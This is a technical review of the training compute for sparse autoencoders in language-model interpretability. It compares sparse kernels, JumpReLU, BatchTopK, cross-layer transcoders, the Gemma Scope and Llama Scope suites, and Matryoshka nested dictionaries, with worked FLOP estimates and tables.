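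The 5% gain over an already sparse baseline was measured with a batch of 64 tokens, while the team's own training runs used about 8,000. The encoder forward pass for 64 tokens takes about 19 billion FLOPs, which an H100 can do in under half a millisecond. Most of the 10 milliseconds probably went on work that doesn't depend on the number of tokens, such as updating the SAE's 302 million parameters. The benchmark therefore shows little about how a step's time divides between encoder and decoder at a normal batch size, or how much a faster decoder could still save.

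T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels*, the documentation for the same team's code, shows a bigger gain over a different baseline. It compares the hand-written TopK kernel with code that PyTorch's compiler generates, at the same width and activation length.

| k | Compiled PyTorch, ms per step | Hand-written kernel, ms per step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.79 | 5.58 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 11.75 | 6.34 | 1.9 |
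| 128 | 18.88 | 7.96 | 2.4 |

The compiled version's time more than doubles as k rises from 32 to 128. A dense multiplication would take the same time at any k, so the compiled code is almost certainly sparse too. The table therefore shows the speedup from a better implementation of a sparse decoder, not the speedup from replacing a dense decoder with a sparse one.

*Flash-SAE* reports a 13.6-fold speedup for the decoder alone. The decoder forward pass is a sixth of the arithmetic in a dense step, so if the figure refers to that pass, the whole step takes only about 15% less time. If the decoder and latent gradients also speed up by as much, the step takes about 46% less time.

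EleutherAI's documentation for its training library gives no kernel timings, so the sixfold figure for SAEs is still only a count of arithmetic operations. None of the timings above compares a complete sparse training step with a complete dense one.

### When dense multiplication is faster

A sparse decoder needs fewer FLOPs than a dense one at almost any k, but on real hardware it is faster only at extreme sparsity. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) timed the two on activations of length 2,048 in *CLT-Forge*. The sparse decoder was faster only when fewer than about 20 latents were active at a width of 16,384, about 50 at 32,768, and about 100 at 65,536. At these thresholds, which are 0.12% to 0.15% of the width, the dense decoder did roughly 650 to 800 times as much arithmetic in the same time.

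GPUs have special circuits for dense multiplication, and dense kernels use memory well because they load a dictionary vector once and apply it to many tokens. A sparse kernel fetches the vectors each token needs from scattered locations in memory. In the GPT-2 example, a batch of 8,192 tokens with k = 32 requires about 262,000 fetches, over ten times the number of vectors in the dictionary. Increasing k adds fetches to the sparse kernel, while increasing the SAE's width slows only the dense kernel. Sparse kernels therefore help most with wide SAEs that have few active latents.

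The thresholds come from one kernel and one set-up, and OpenAI's kernels may well do better. Still, the thresholds fall within the range of k that people use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a k of 50 to 150. Draye and colleagues' kernel would be slower than dense multiplication for every k in that range at width 16,384, and for many at 65,536.

Some training schedules also keep k high for much of the run. In its experiments on wide dictionaries, EleutherAI started k at four times the length of the activation vector and lowered it steadily over the first four-fifths of training. With such a schedule, a sparse decoder may be no faster than a dense one until late in the run.

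### ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders

The kernels work with any activation function that makes most of z exactly zero, not only TopK. As with TopK, a latent that ReLU sets to zero gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. JumpReLU also learns a threshold for each latent, and a latent just below its threshold still contributes to that threshold's gradient. Computing this gradient takes a few simple operations per latent and no additional matrix multiplication.

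Sparse kernels are harder to use with ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders because the number of active latents varies. A TopK autoencoder produces exactly k indices per token, so the code can reserve the right amount of memory in advance. With ReLU or JumpReLU, it has to count the active latents first or reserve more memory than it expects to need. Sparse kernels also save little computation early in training, because an untrained ReLU autoencoder typically activates around half its latents on any token, and the count falls only as the sparsity penalty takes effect.

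Draye and colleagues handle this by monitoring L0 during training. Their code starts with dense multiplication and switches to the sparse decoder once L0 falls below the break-even point. In a JumpReLU run on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents per layer, L0 had fallen below 100 by a third of the way through, so roughly the last two-thirds of training could benefit from the sparse decoder.

### Cross-layer transcoders

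Draye and colleagues built their sparse decoder for cross-layer transcoders, which gain much more from it than ordinary SAEs do. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP block in the language model (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can write to that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders take more compute and memory to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, but are a better stand-in for the original model even at equal compute.

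Sparse kernels can save more computation when a model has extra decoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Each transcoder has 36 encoder matrices and 36 + 35 + … + 1 = 666 decoder matrices. A dense step takes two multiplications per encoder matrix (the forward pass and its gradient) and three per decoder matrix, or 2,070 in total. The design has no offsets, so there is no pre-bias gradient. Only the 36 encoder forward passes have to stay dense, so the saving is limited to a factor of about 57, compared with 6 for an autoencoder with one decoder.

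Zhuo and colleagues timed four versions of the training step on 128 GPUs, with 8,192 tokens per batch and an average of 10 active latents per layer. They measured a speedup of 2.9.

| Version | Step, seconds | Compute and memory access | Communication | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both split by latent, dense | 1.025 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 1.0 |
| Decoder split by output dimension, dense | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.101 | 1.9 |
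| Same split, active vectors copied and then added | 0.436 | 0.334 | 0.102 | 2.4 |
| Same split, copying and adding fused | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.074 | 2.9 |

Zhuo and colleagues gave each GPU a slice of the output vector, so the GPUs only exchange the few active latents. When each GPU instead holds a share of the latents, it produces a partial reconstruction of every layer, and the GPUs have to exchange these and add them up. The new layout alone made the training step 1.9 times faster, and kernels that skip the zeros added a further factor of about 1.6. The layout also depends on sparsity, because sending all the latents for each token would take much longer.

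Memory access probably accounts for much of the gap between 57 and 2.9. With 32,768 latents per layer, the transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the language model it describes, and training must update all of them no matter how few latents fire. The speedup also applies only after k reaches its final value. Zhuo and colleagues started their runs with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced this to 360 over about the first quarter of training.

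## JumpReLU and BatchTopK: letting the number of active features vary

JumpReLU and BatchTopK, both from 2024, drop TopK's rule that every token gets exactly k active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, and the latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds that threshold. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents for a whole batch and keeps the largest activations across all its tokens. Both keep the same encoder and decoder matrices, so a dense training step still takes about 12Md FLOPs per token. Any compute savings have to come from lower error at the same L0, a faster selection step or fewer tuning runs.

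### A threshold for each latent

JumpReLU comes from Google DeepMind. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the encoder's ReLU with a function that jumps:

JumpReLU(p) = p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here p is a latent's pre-activation and θ is its threshold, a positive number that training adjusts separately for each latent.

In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent often activates on tokens where its feature is absent, because its pre-activation is low but still above zero. Lowering the encoder offset b_enc removes these false alarms, but it also lowers the latent's value on tokens where the feature is present. JumpReLU's threshold removes the false alarms without lowering that value.

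The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The last term is λ times the number of non-zero entries in z. Unlike the L1 penalty, it depends only on how many latents fire, so it causes no shrinkage.

### How the threshold learns

Ordinary gradient descent can't train θ on this loss because the derivative with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. A tiny increase in θ leaves the latents' activations unchanged on almost every token, so the loss stays the same. On a rare token, the increase switches a latent off and the loss jumps.

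The average loss over all possible tokens is smooth, though, because raising θ silences the latent on gradually more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

slope = (C − λ) · f(θ)

f(θ) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. C is the average increase in squared error when the latent goes silent on a token right at the threshold. Each silenced latent also saves λ. Training therefore raises θ while C is below λ, lowers it while C is above λ, and settles where the two are equal.

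With this penalty, a latent should fire only if it reduces the squared error by at least λ. In the simplest case, the dictionary vector has unit length and the reconstruction leaves no error along it. Setting a latent of strength θ to zero then adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles at √λ. For λ = 6 × 10⁻⁴, one of the values used for Gemma Scope, the threshold is about 0.024 when activations are scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

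To estimate the slope from a batch, the researchers use a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real step function, but the backward pass uses a made-up derivative in place of the true one. This derivative is non-zero only when the pre-activation falls inside a narrow window around θ. The width of the window, ε, is the bandwidth. For a batch of N tokens, the estimated slope is

(1/(Nε)) Σ (c − λ), with c = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

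The sum covers only the tokens whose pre-activation is within ε/2 of θ, and d is the latent's dictionary vector. For a given token, c is an estimate of how much the error would rise if the latent were set to zero.

The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, but a window that is too wide includes tokens that give little information about what happens at the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that a low bandwidth can stop the thresholds from training at all, which leaves an SAE that isn't sparse, while a high one gives good sparsity but worse reconstructions. They settled on 0.001 after trying several layers and sites. Even then, the estimate for a single batch must be rough, because at an L0 of 70 and a width of 131,072, the average latent fires on only about two tokens in a batch of 4,096.

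The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder matrices learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do in TopK.

### Comparison with Gated and TopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on activations from three layers of Gemma 2 9B. In each layer they used the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which carries the running sum of everything the layers have added. Every autoencoder had 131,072 latents and had converged by the end of its training on 8 billion tokens.

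At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently had a lower delta loss than Gated, and it matched TopK or did slightly better. The researchers call JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over the usual methods, which seems right. They tested only one language model in full, though preliminary runs on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

JumpReLU had few dead latents without any auxiliary loss. TopK also had few, but it was trained with an auxiliary loss, AuxK. About 40% of the original Gated design's latents were dead at layer 20, even though the team periodically re-initialised dead latents.

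JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but each one adds at least 0.1 to L0, so 78 of them would account for at least 7.8 of the active latents on an average token. Five human raters judged 405 examples from randomly chosen latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable.

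### What JumpReLU saves per step

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that JumpReLU SAEs are more efficient to train than TopK or Gated SAEs, but they argue from the operations involved and don't give timings. A JumpReLU training step compares each pre-activation with its own threshold, whereas TopK has to find the k largest. A Gated SAE has to run the decoder twice because its loss includes a second reconstruction.

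Skipping the selection probably saves little training time now. For their own TopK runs, the researchers used an approximate selection routine that was much faster than the exact one and gave similar results. According to Dziarmaga and colleagues' timings, removing the selection from BatchTopK entirely would make a training step 1.23 to 1.33 times faster, and their quicker exact routine already achieves most of that speedup.

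Omitting AuxK may save more computation, at least with dense kernels, where AuxK increases the arithmetic in each training step by about half. AuxK adds little arithmetic with sparse kernels, but sparse kernels are harder to use with JumpReLU.

### Sharing k across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) keeps TopK's direct control over L0 but applies it to the whole batch rather than to each token. For a batch of n tokens, the SAE keeps the n × k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Tokens have k active latents on average, but a single token can have many more or fewer. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the AuxK term.

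Suppose a batch has two tokens, one easy and one hard, and k = 2. The SAE has four latents with orthogonal unit dictionary vectors, and the pre-activations equal the true feature strengths. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the values the SAE drops.

| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy token | 5.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 5.0, 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Hard token | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.2 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 |
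| Total squared error | | 4.14 | 0.30 |

Both methods use four latents. TopK has to keep the easy token's 0.4 and drop the hard token's 2.0, and dropping the 2.0 causes almost all of its error. BatchTopK keeps the 2.0 instead of the 0.4.

But the easy token's latents depend on which token shares its batch. If we replace the hard token with one whose pre-activations are 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the four largest values become 5.0, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, so the easy token gets three latents instead of one. This matters much less in training, where a batch of 4,096 tokens with k = 32 keeps 131,072 values and no single token can shift the cutoff far. After training, it would be a nuisance, because a researcher studying one sentence would get different features depending on what else was in the batch.

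After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest positive value that survives in each of a number of batches and take the average:

θ = average over batches of (smallest positive value kept)

In the first batch above, the smallest value kept is 2.0. If it is 1.6 in another batch, the threshold is their average, 1.8. The easy token then has one active latent and the hard token has three, regardless of the other tokens in the batch. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold shared by all latents.

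JumpReLU could have made the same selection from the start. In the example, any threshold from 0.4 up to just below 2.0 keeps the same four values, which corresponds to a λ between 0.16 and 4. A researcher using JumpReLU sets the penalty for each active latent and then finds out how many fire, whereas BatchTopK lets the researcher set that number directly and derives the cutoff from it.

### Results on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

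Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens for each. They used widths from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 small and a width of 16,384 on Gemma. They set k to 16, 32 and 64.

BatchTopK outperformed TopK in most comparisons. With k = 32 on GPT-2 small, it had lower reconstruction error and lower delta loss at nearly every width. At a width of 12,288, it did better at all three values of k. On Gemma, it had lower error in every comparison.

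Against JumpReLU, the results depended on the language model:

| Language model | Lower reconstruction error | Lower delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | BatchTopK at k = 16, 32 and 64 | BatchTopK at k = 16, 32 and 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK at k = 16, 32 and 64 | BatchTopK at k = 16, JumpReLU at 32 and 64 |

The conflicting results on Gemma make it hard to say which method is better, although BatchTopK came first at low L0 in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison on the same language model. Training length may also matter, because JumpReLU's thresholds are learned from the few tokens that fall inside a narrow window, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU on eight times as many tokens as Bussmann and colleagues did.

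The number of active latents per token in BatchTopK ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens each sequence, which carries almost no information. This marker can't explain much of the improvement, because it makes up only about one token in 128. If it uses one latent instead of 32, the other tokens gain only about 0.24 of a latent each. Most of the benefit must come from differences between ordinary tokens.

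### The search for λ

JumpReLU's main disadvantage in 2024 was that researchers had to search for the λ that gives a particular L0. Bussmann and colleagues list the values they ended up with:

| L0 wanted | λ, GPT-2 small | λ, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Halving L0 required multiplying the penalty λ by about 2.2 on GPT-2 small, but by four to five on Gemma. A researcher who tuned λ on GPT-2 small and scaled it by the same rule on Gemma would have missed the target L0 and needed another training run for each miss.

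Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already described a way to avoid this search. They replace the penalty with one that pulls L0 towards a target T:

penalty = λ(‖z‖₀/T − 1)²

With λ = 1, SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B came close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty.

A fixed λ works here because the marginal penalty, the amount added by one more active latent, now depends on how far L0 is above the target. If the penalty uses the batch's average L0, the marginal penalty is 2λ(L0/T − 1)/T. At the same layer, Lieberum and colleagues got an L0 of about 50 with the ordinary penalty, which adds 6 × 10⁻⁴ per active latent. With a target of 50 and λ = 1, the marginal penalty reaches that level when L0 is 1.5% too high, at about 50.8. Changing λ would only change the size of this overshoot.

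It matters whether the penalty uses the batch average or each token's own count. The formula in the paper is for a single token, and averaging it over tokens gives

(mean L0/T − 1)² + (variance of the count)/T²

The second term penalises variation in the number of latents used per token, which JumpReLU is supposed to allow. Using the batch average removes that term.

Training towards a target is now common. He and colleagues at Alibaba used targets of 80 and 160 for their Qwen3 suite. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two numbers, both as JumpReLU targets and as values of k for BatchTopK. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) sets JumpReLU's target to match the k of its other designs, but still lists three values of λ for its ReLU autoencoders. All three keep the bandwidth at 0.001. The 2024 objection that JumpReLU needs a compute-heavy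 search therefore applies mainly to the original penalty.

The thresholds can also be set without gradients. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of JumpReLU that takes its initial thresholds from the data and recalibrates them periodically. This avoids the straight-through estimator's noisy gradient estimates, but requires a schedule for recalibrating the thresholds.

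### Loosening the link between tokens

When a batch is split across several chips, each holding a full copy of the SAE, plain TopK can select latents for each token without communication between chips. Exact BatchTopK has to compare values across chips because it selects from the whole batch. Selecting the largest values within each chip's share of the tokens avoids this, and with thousands of tokens per chip, each chip's cutoff should be close to the whole-batch cutoff.

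For sparse kernels, BatchTopK falls between TopK and JumpReLU. The number of active latents varies from token to token, but the total for the batch is fixed in advance, so the code can allocate the right amount of memory.

The threshold used after training doesn't require a separate pass over the data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tracks it during training as a running average with a decay of 0.999, which averages over roughly the last thousand batches. This smooths out differences between batches and follows the cutoff as the SAE changes.

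### Giving a trained TopK autoencoder a threshold

A researcher can also train with plain TopK and switch to a threshold at the end. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Llama Scope* with 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer at four positions, one of them for transcoders, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. They trained with k = 50 and then chose a threshold that lets 50 latents through on average.

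Quality was nearly identical with and without the threshold across 32 SAEs, one for the residual stream of each layer. Switching to the threshold takes almost no compute because it requires no further training, and it means that a latent is no longer set to zero just because others are stronger.

The drawback is that L0 can drift on new text. On documents of up to 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, L0 rose from 50 to 55, whereas TopK would have kept it at 50. By the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was also 12% higher than on the training data.

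In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used the same switch to reduce the computation needed to obtain features. They trained a TopK autoencoder with about 512,000 latents and k = 64 on GPT-4o activations from 136 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. Their classifiers for content such as harassment or violence worked well with about 1,000 of the latents.

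With TopK, the encoder has to compute all 512,000 pre-activations to find out whether any of those 1,000 latents fire. A shared threshold lets it compute only those 1,000, with about 1/500 of the arithmetic. This saves compute whenever someone uses the SAE, but not during training.

He and colleagues at Fudan University also allowed 4,096 active latents per token at the start of training, equal to the length of the activation vector, and lowered this limit to 50 over the first 10% of steps. Without this schedule, many latents didn't start firing until about a third of the way through training. With it, training reached the same final error sooner. The team used no auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem.

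### The cost of Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope was the largest published use of JumpReLU in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Most of the SAEs come in several sparsity levels, and counting each version separately gives over 2,000 SAEs.

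| SAE width | Training tokens per SAE |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion |
| 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion |

Most of the compute went into training the SAEs, and very little into running Gemma. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, so 20% of that is about 6.3 × 10²². By the 12Md count, training one SAE of width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B (d = 3,584) takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs over 8 billion tokens. The model has 42 layers with three sites each. With five sparsity levels per site, roughly the average for the suite, there would be 630 SAEs. Training them would take 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly half of the 6.3 × 10²². Running the language model once over the same tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about as much as training three SAEs.

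The team varied the sparsity level by training SAEs with different values of λ. Most of these runs were useful, since the team released the resulting SAEs. But a researcher who needed only one L0 at each site, and could set it directly, would need about a fifth of the compute to train SAEs.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations partly because of the sweep, so that they could vary λ separately from the other settings, and partly so that they could retrain SAEs whenever they wanted. Activations for every site and layer of the two smaller models took about 17 pebibytes, out of roughly 20 in total. They note that generating activations during training would be better if the exact settings were known in advance.

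For Llama Scope, the Fudan team instead generated activations during training and kept them only in a temporary buffer. Each GPU ran its own copy of Llama to fill the buffer but held only part of the SAE. They report that this lets a researcher train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100 GPU without storing activations. However, Llama had to process the same text again for each additional SAE width at the same site.

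### Which design the later suites chose

Google DeepMind used JumpReLU again for its next suite, on the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) again cite its slightly better reconstruction at a given L0. This time they also chose it because it let them add a penalty on latents that fire too often, which were its main weakness in the 2024 comparison. How often a latent fires is its average contribution to L0, so the straight-through estimator can provide a gradient for that frequency too. They also trained towards target L0 values from 10 to 150.

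| Suite | Year | Selection during training | How the team set L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | JumpReLU | Several values of λ |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | TopK, then a shared threshold | k = 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | JumpReLU | Targets from 10 to 150 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | 2026 | JumpReLU | Targets of 80 and 160 |

The Alibaba team behind the last of these cites the same slight advantage, along with JumpReLU's strong results in Gemma Scope. The agreement between suites is weaker evidence than it seems, because the claim goes back largely to Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 9B, and several of the same researchers worked on both Gemma Scope suites.

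None of these suites uses BatchTopK, although it is common in research papers that compare designs. The choice between JumpReLU and BatchTopK probably affects training compute less than it did in 2024. Researchers can now set L0 in advance with either design, both end up with thresholds, and faster selection has removed most of the difference in step time. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), another large suite, covers every layer of seven Qwen models and labels each SAE with its L0, either 50 or 100.

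## Matryoshka dictionaries and other ways to train several autoencoders in one run

Suites such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope contain several SAEs for the same layer, with different widths or L0 values, and each one takes its own training run. Training with a nested loss instead produces one SAE whose parts also work as smaller or sparser SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests SAEs of different widths in this way, in a design named after Russian nesting dolls.

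A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and has a series of sizes that ends at the full width M. For each size m, the first m latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves:

x̂_m = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b_pre

Here z_i is the strength of latent i and d_i is its dictionary vector. The loss adds up the errors for all sizes:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α · (AuxK loss)

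The main experiments used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 to only one, so the early latents have to be useful on many tokens while the late ones can specialise. The encoder is an ordinary BatchTopK one, which selects latents once from the whole dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the features rather than reduce training compute. They aimed to fix feature splitting and feature absorption, which both get worse as dictionaries get wider.

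### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting happens when a wide SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Such splitting is often harmless, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

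Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that seems to fire on tokens starting with S, but it doesn't fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its dictionary vector contains some of the "starts with S" direction. That vector is only about a fifth as well aligned with the direction as the main latent's vector, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount. When the researchers removed the direction from the "short" latent, it no longer had much effect on Gemma's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

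Sparsity causes this. Suppose p is the direction for "starts with S", c is the direction for "short", and both are unit vectors at right angles. The activation is p + c for "short" and p for another S word. The table compares two dictionaries, each with p as its first latent.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vectors | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Active latents on another S word | 1 | 1 |
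| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Error on "short", both latents available | 0 | 0 |
| Error on "short", first latent only | 1 | 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but training an ordinary SAE favors absorption because it uses one fewer latent on "short". The last row shows how the nested loss changes this. If the first latent, "starts with S", is in an inner group and the second is in an outer one, the inner group has to reconstruct "short" without the second latent. Turning off the "starts with S" latent then adds 1 to the loss on every such token. This penalty doesn't apply when both latents are in the same group.

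Bussmann and colleagues saw the expected effect in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept the general one intact.

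### What the nested loss adds to a training step

The extra arithmetic depends on how the code computes the partial reconstructions. Suppose it decodes each prefix (the first m latents) from scratch with dense multiplications, and each prefix is twice as long as the one before. The decoder forward pass then covers M + M/2 + M/4 + … latents, or nearly 2M. The computations for the decoder gradient and the latent gradient also nearly double, while the other three matrix computations stay the same. A training step therefore goes from 12Md to about 18Md FLOPs per token, an increase of about 50%. With the five sizes above, the increase is 41%.

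Each prefix contains the previous one, so the code can avoid nearly all of this extra work by decoding only the new latents and adding them to a running total, as Bussmann and colleagues' example code does. Dense arithmetic then stays at about 12Md, and a sparse decoder likewise adds each active latent only once. The remaining extra work is computing five errors instead of one, which takes tens of thousands of FLOPs per token on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 302 million for the encoder forward pass.

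Nested sizes barely change the amount of arithmetic, but they do make training slower. Bussmann and colleagues report that five nested sizes made training take about 50% longer. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, used three sizes with OpenAI's sparse kernels, and each step took about 25% longer. They report that this overhead shrinks quickly for larger and sparser SAEs. Most of the extra time probably goes on moving data through memory and launching more small operations, and better kernels could remove much of it.

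### Worse reconstruction, better features

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with existing SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows the results at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
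| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The nested SAE also beat BatchTopK at every L0 on 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the language of a text from the most relevant latent, and was the best of the seven designs at low L0. It was clearly better at removing one concept without damaging others. Karvonen and colleagues likewise report that nested SAEs reconstruct slightly worse but separate concepts much better. They found that widening a non-hierarchical dictionary can make it worse at isolating concepts, whereas Bussmann and colleagues' nested SAEs mostly improved or held steady as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

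On small models trained only to play chess or Othello, the nested SAEs recovered the state of the board no better than the other SAEs did, and on chess they got somewhat worse at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the observation that nested training still leaves some redundancy between latents.

If the goal is reconstruction, the nested loss wastes compute. It lowers the explained variance from 72% to 70%, which raises the unexplained part from 28% to 30%, or by about 7%. In the *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* results for Gemma 2 2B, widening a TopK dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the error by 11%. At that rate, making up the difference would take a dictionary about twice as wide, on top of the 50% longer training. This estimate is rough, because the two sets of SAEs differ in L0 and training data. The gap also matters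 less for the language model's behaviour, since at higher L0 Gemma predicted text about equally well with either SAE's reconstructions in place.

### How many levels, and how much weight on each

The number of sizes controls the trade-off between reconstruction and absorption. In shorter runs of 200 million tokens, Bussmann and colleagues found that three sizes gave better loss recovered but more absorption than five. Ten sizes reduced absorption slightly further, but loss recovered fell a lot and the latents became harder to explain. Weighting each size by the number of latents it adds brought the language model's loss close to its loss with BatchTopK, but somewhat reduced the improvement in absorption.

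They also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which worked about as well as fixed sizes or slightly worse. Peter and Søgaard got better results with random sizes, perhaps because they wanted an SAE that could be cut off at any length.

Nested training also has the side effect of blending correlated features, because an inner prefix is effectively a very narrow SAE. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this blending in narrow SAEs in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a single-latent SAE on data containing two features. The first feature was present in 25% of cases, and the second appeared only alongside the first, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also picked up a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first.

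Mixing the features in this way lowers the reconstruction error. The best single direction v maximises the average of (v·x)², and for this data it contains 0.24 units of the second feature for every unit of the first. On Gemma 2 2B, blending was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, and the innermost prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiments has only 2,048 latents. Chanin and his co-authors call this blending "hedging", and conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Adjusting the weight on each level gives a better balance, but both problems remain.

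### Can one nested run replace several?

Bussmann and colleagues trained one Matryoshka SAE with nested prefixes of 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 latents, and five separate BatchTopK SAEs with the same widths and about the same L0 values. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance. The difference in the language model's loss shrank as the prefixes grew. A researcher who wants the most accurate small SAE is therefore still better off training it separately.

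Peter and Søgaard got a more encouraging result on Gemma 2 2B with widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. Their nested SAE matched an ordinary TopK SAE at full width, and its prefixes reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained at the smaller widths. But they trained on only 50 million tokens of activations from an early layer, so the result may not hold for SAEs trained to convergence.

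They also tested a simpler method that needs no change to training, which ranks the latents of an ordinary TopK SAE by mean squared activation and keeps only the highest. This works because a small share of the latents accounts for most of the reconstruction. The shortened SAE performed about as well as one trained from scratch at the same width, though not quite as well as the nested SAE's prefix.

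Sorting works less well when the original dictionary is much wider than the part kept. The first 16,384 latents of a 65,536-latent SAE performed better than an SAE trained with only 16,384 latents, but worse than the first 16,384 latents of a 32,768-latent SAE. Peter and Søgaard suspect the cause is feature splitting, in which a general feature is spread over more latents as the dictionary widens.

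The evidence on interpretability is mixed. Peter and Søgaard gave a language model written explanations of latents and asked it to predict where they would fire. Its predictions were worse for the nested SAE than for TopK. Within the nested SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost set. Bussmann and colleagues ran a similar test with a different language model and found Matryoshka and BatchTopK about equally interpretable.

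Even if the prefixes were perfect substitutes, they would save only a modest share of SAE training compute, because the widest SAE takes most of it. Peter and Søgaard's three widths add up to 114,688 latents, so training only the widest takes 57% of the arithmetic needed to train all three. If each step takes 25% longer, this rises to 71%. When each width is double the previous one, the saving is always less than half.

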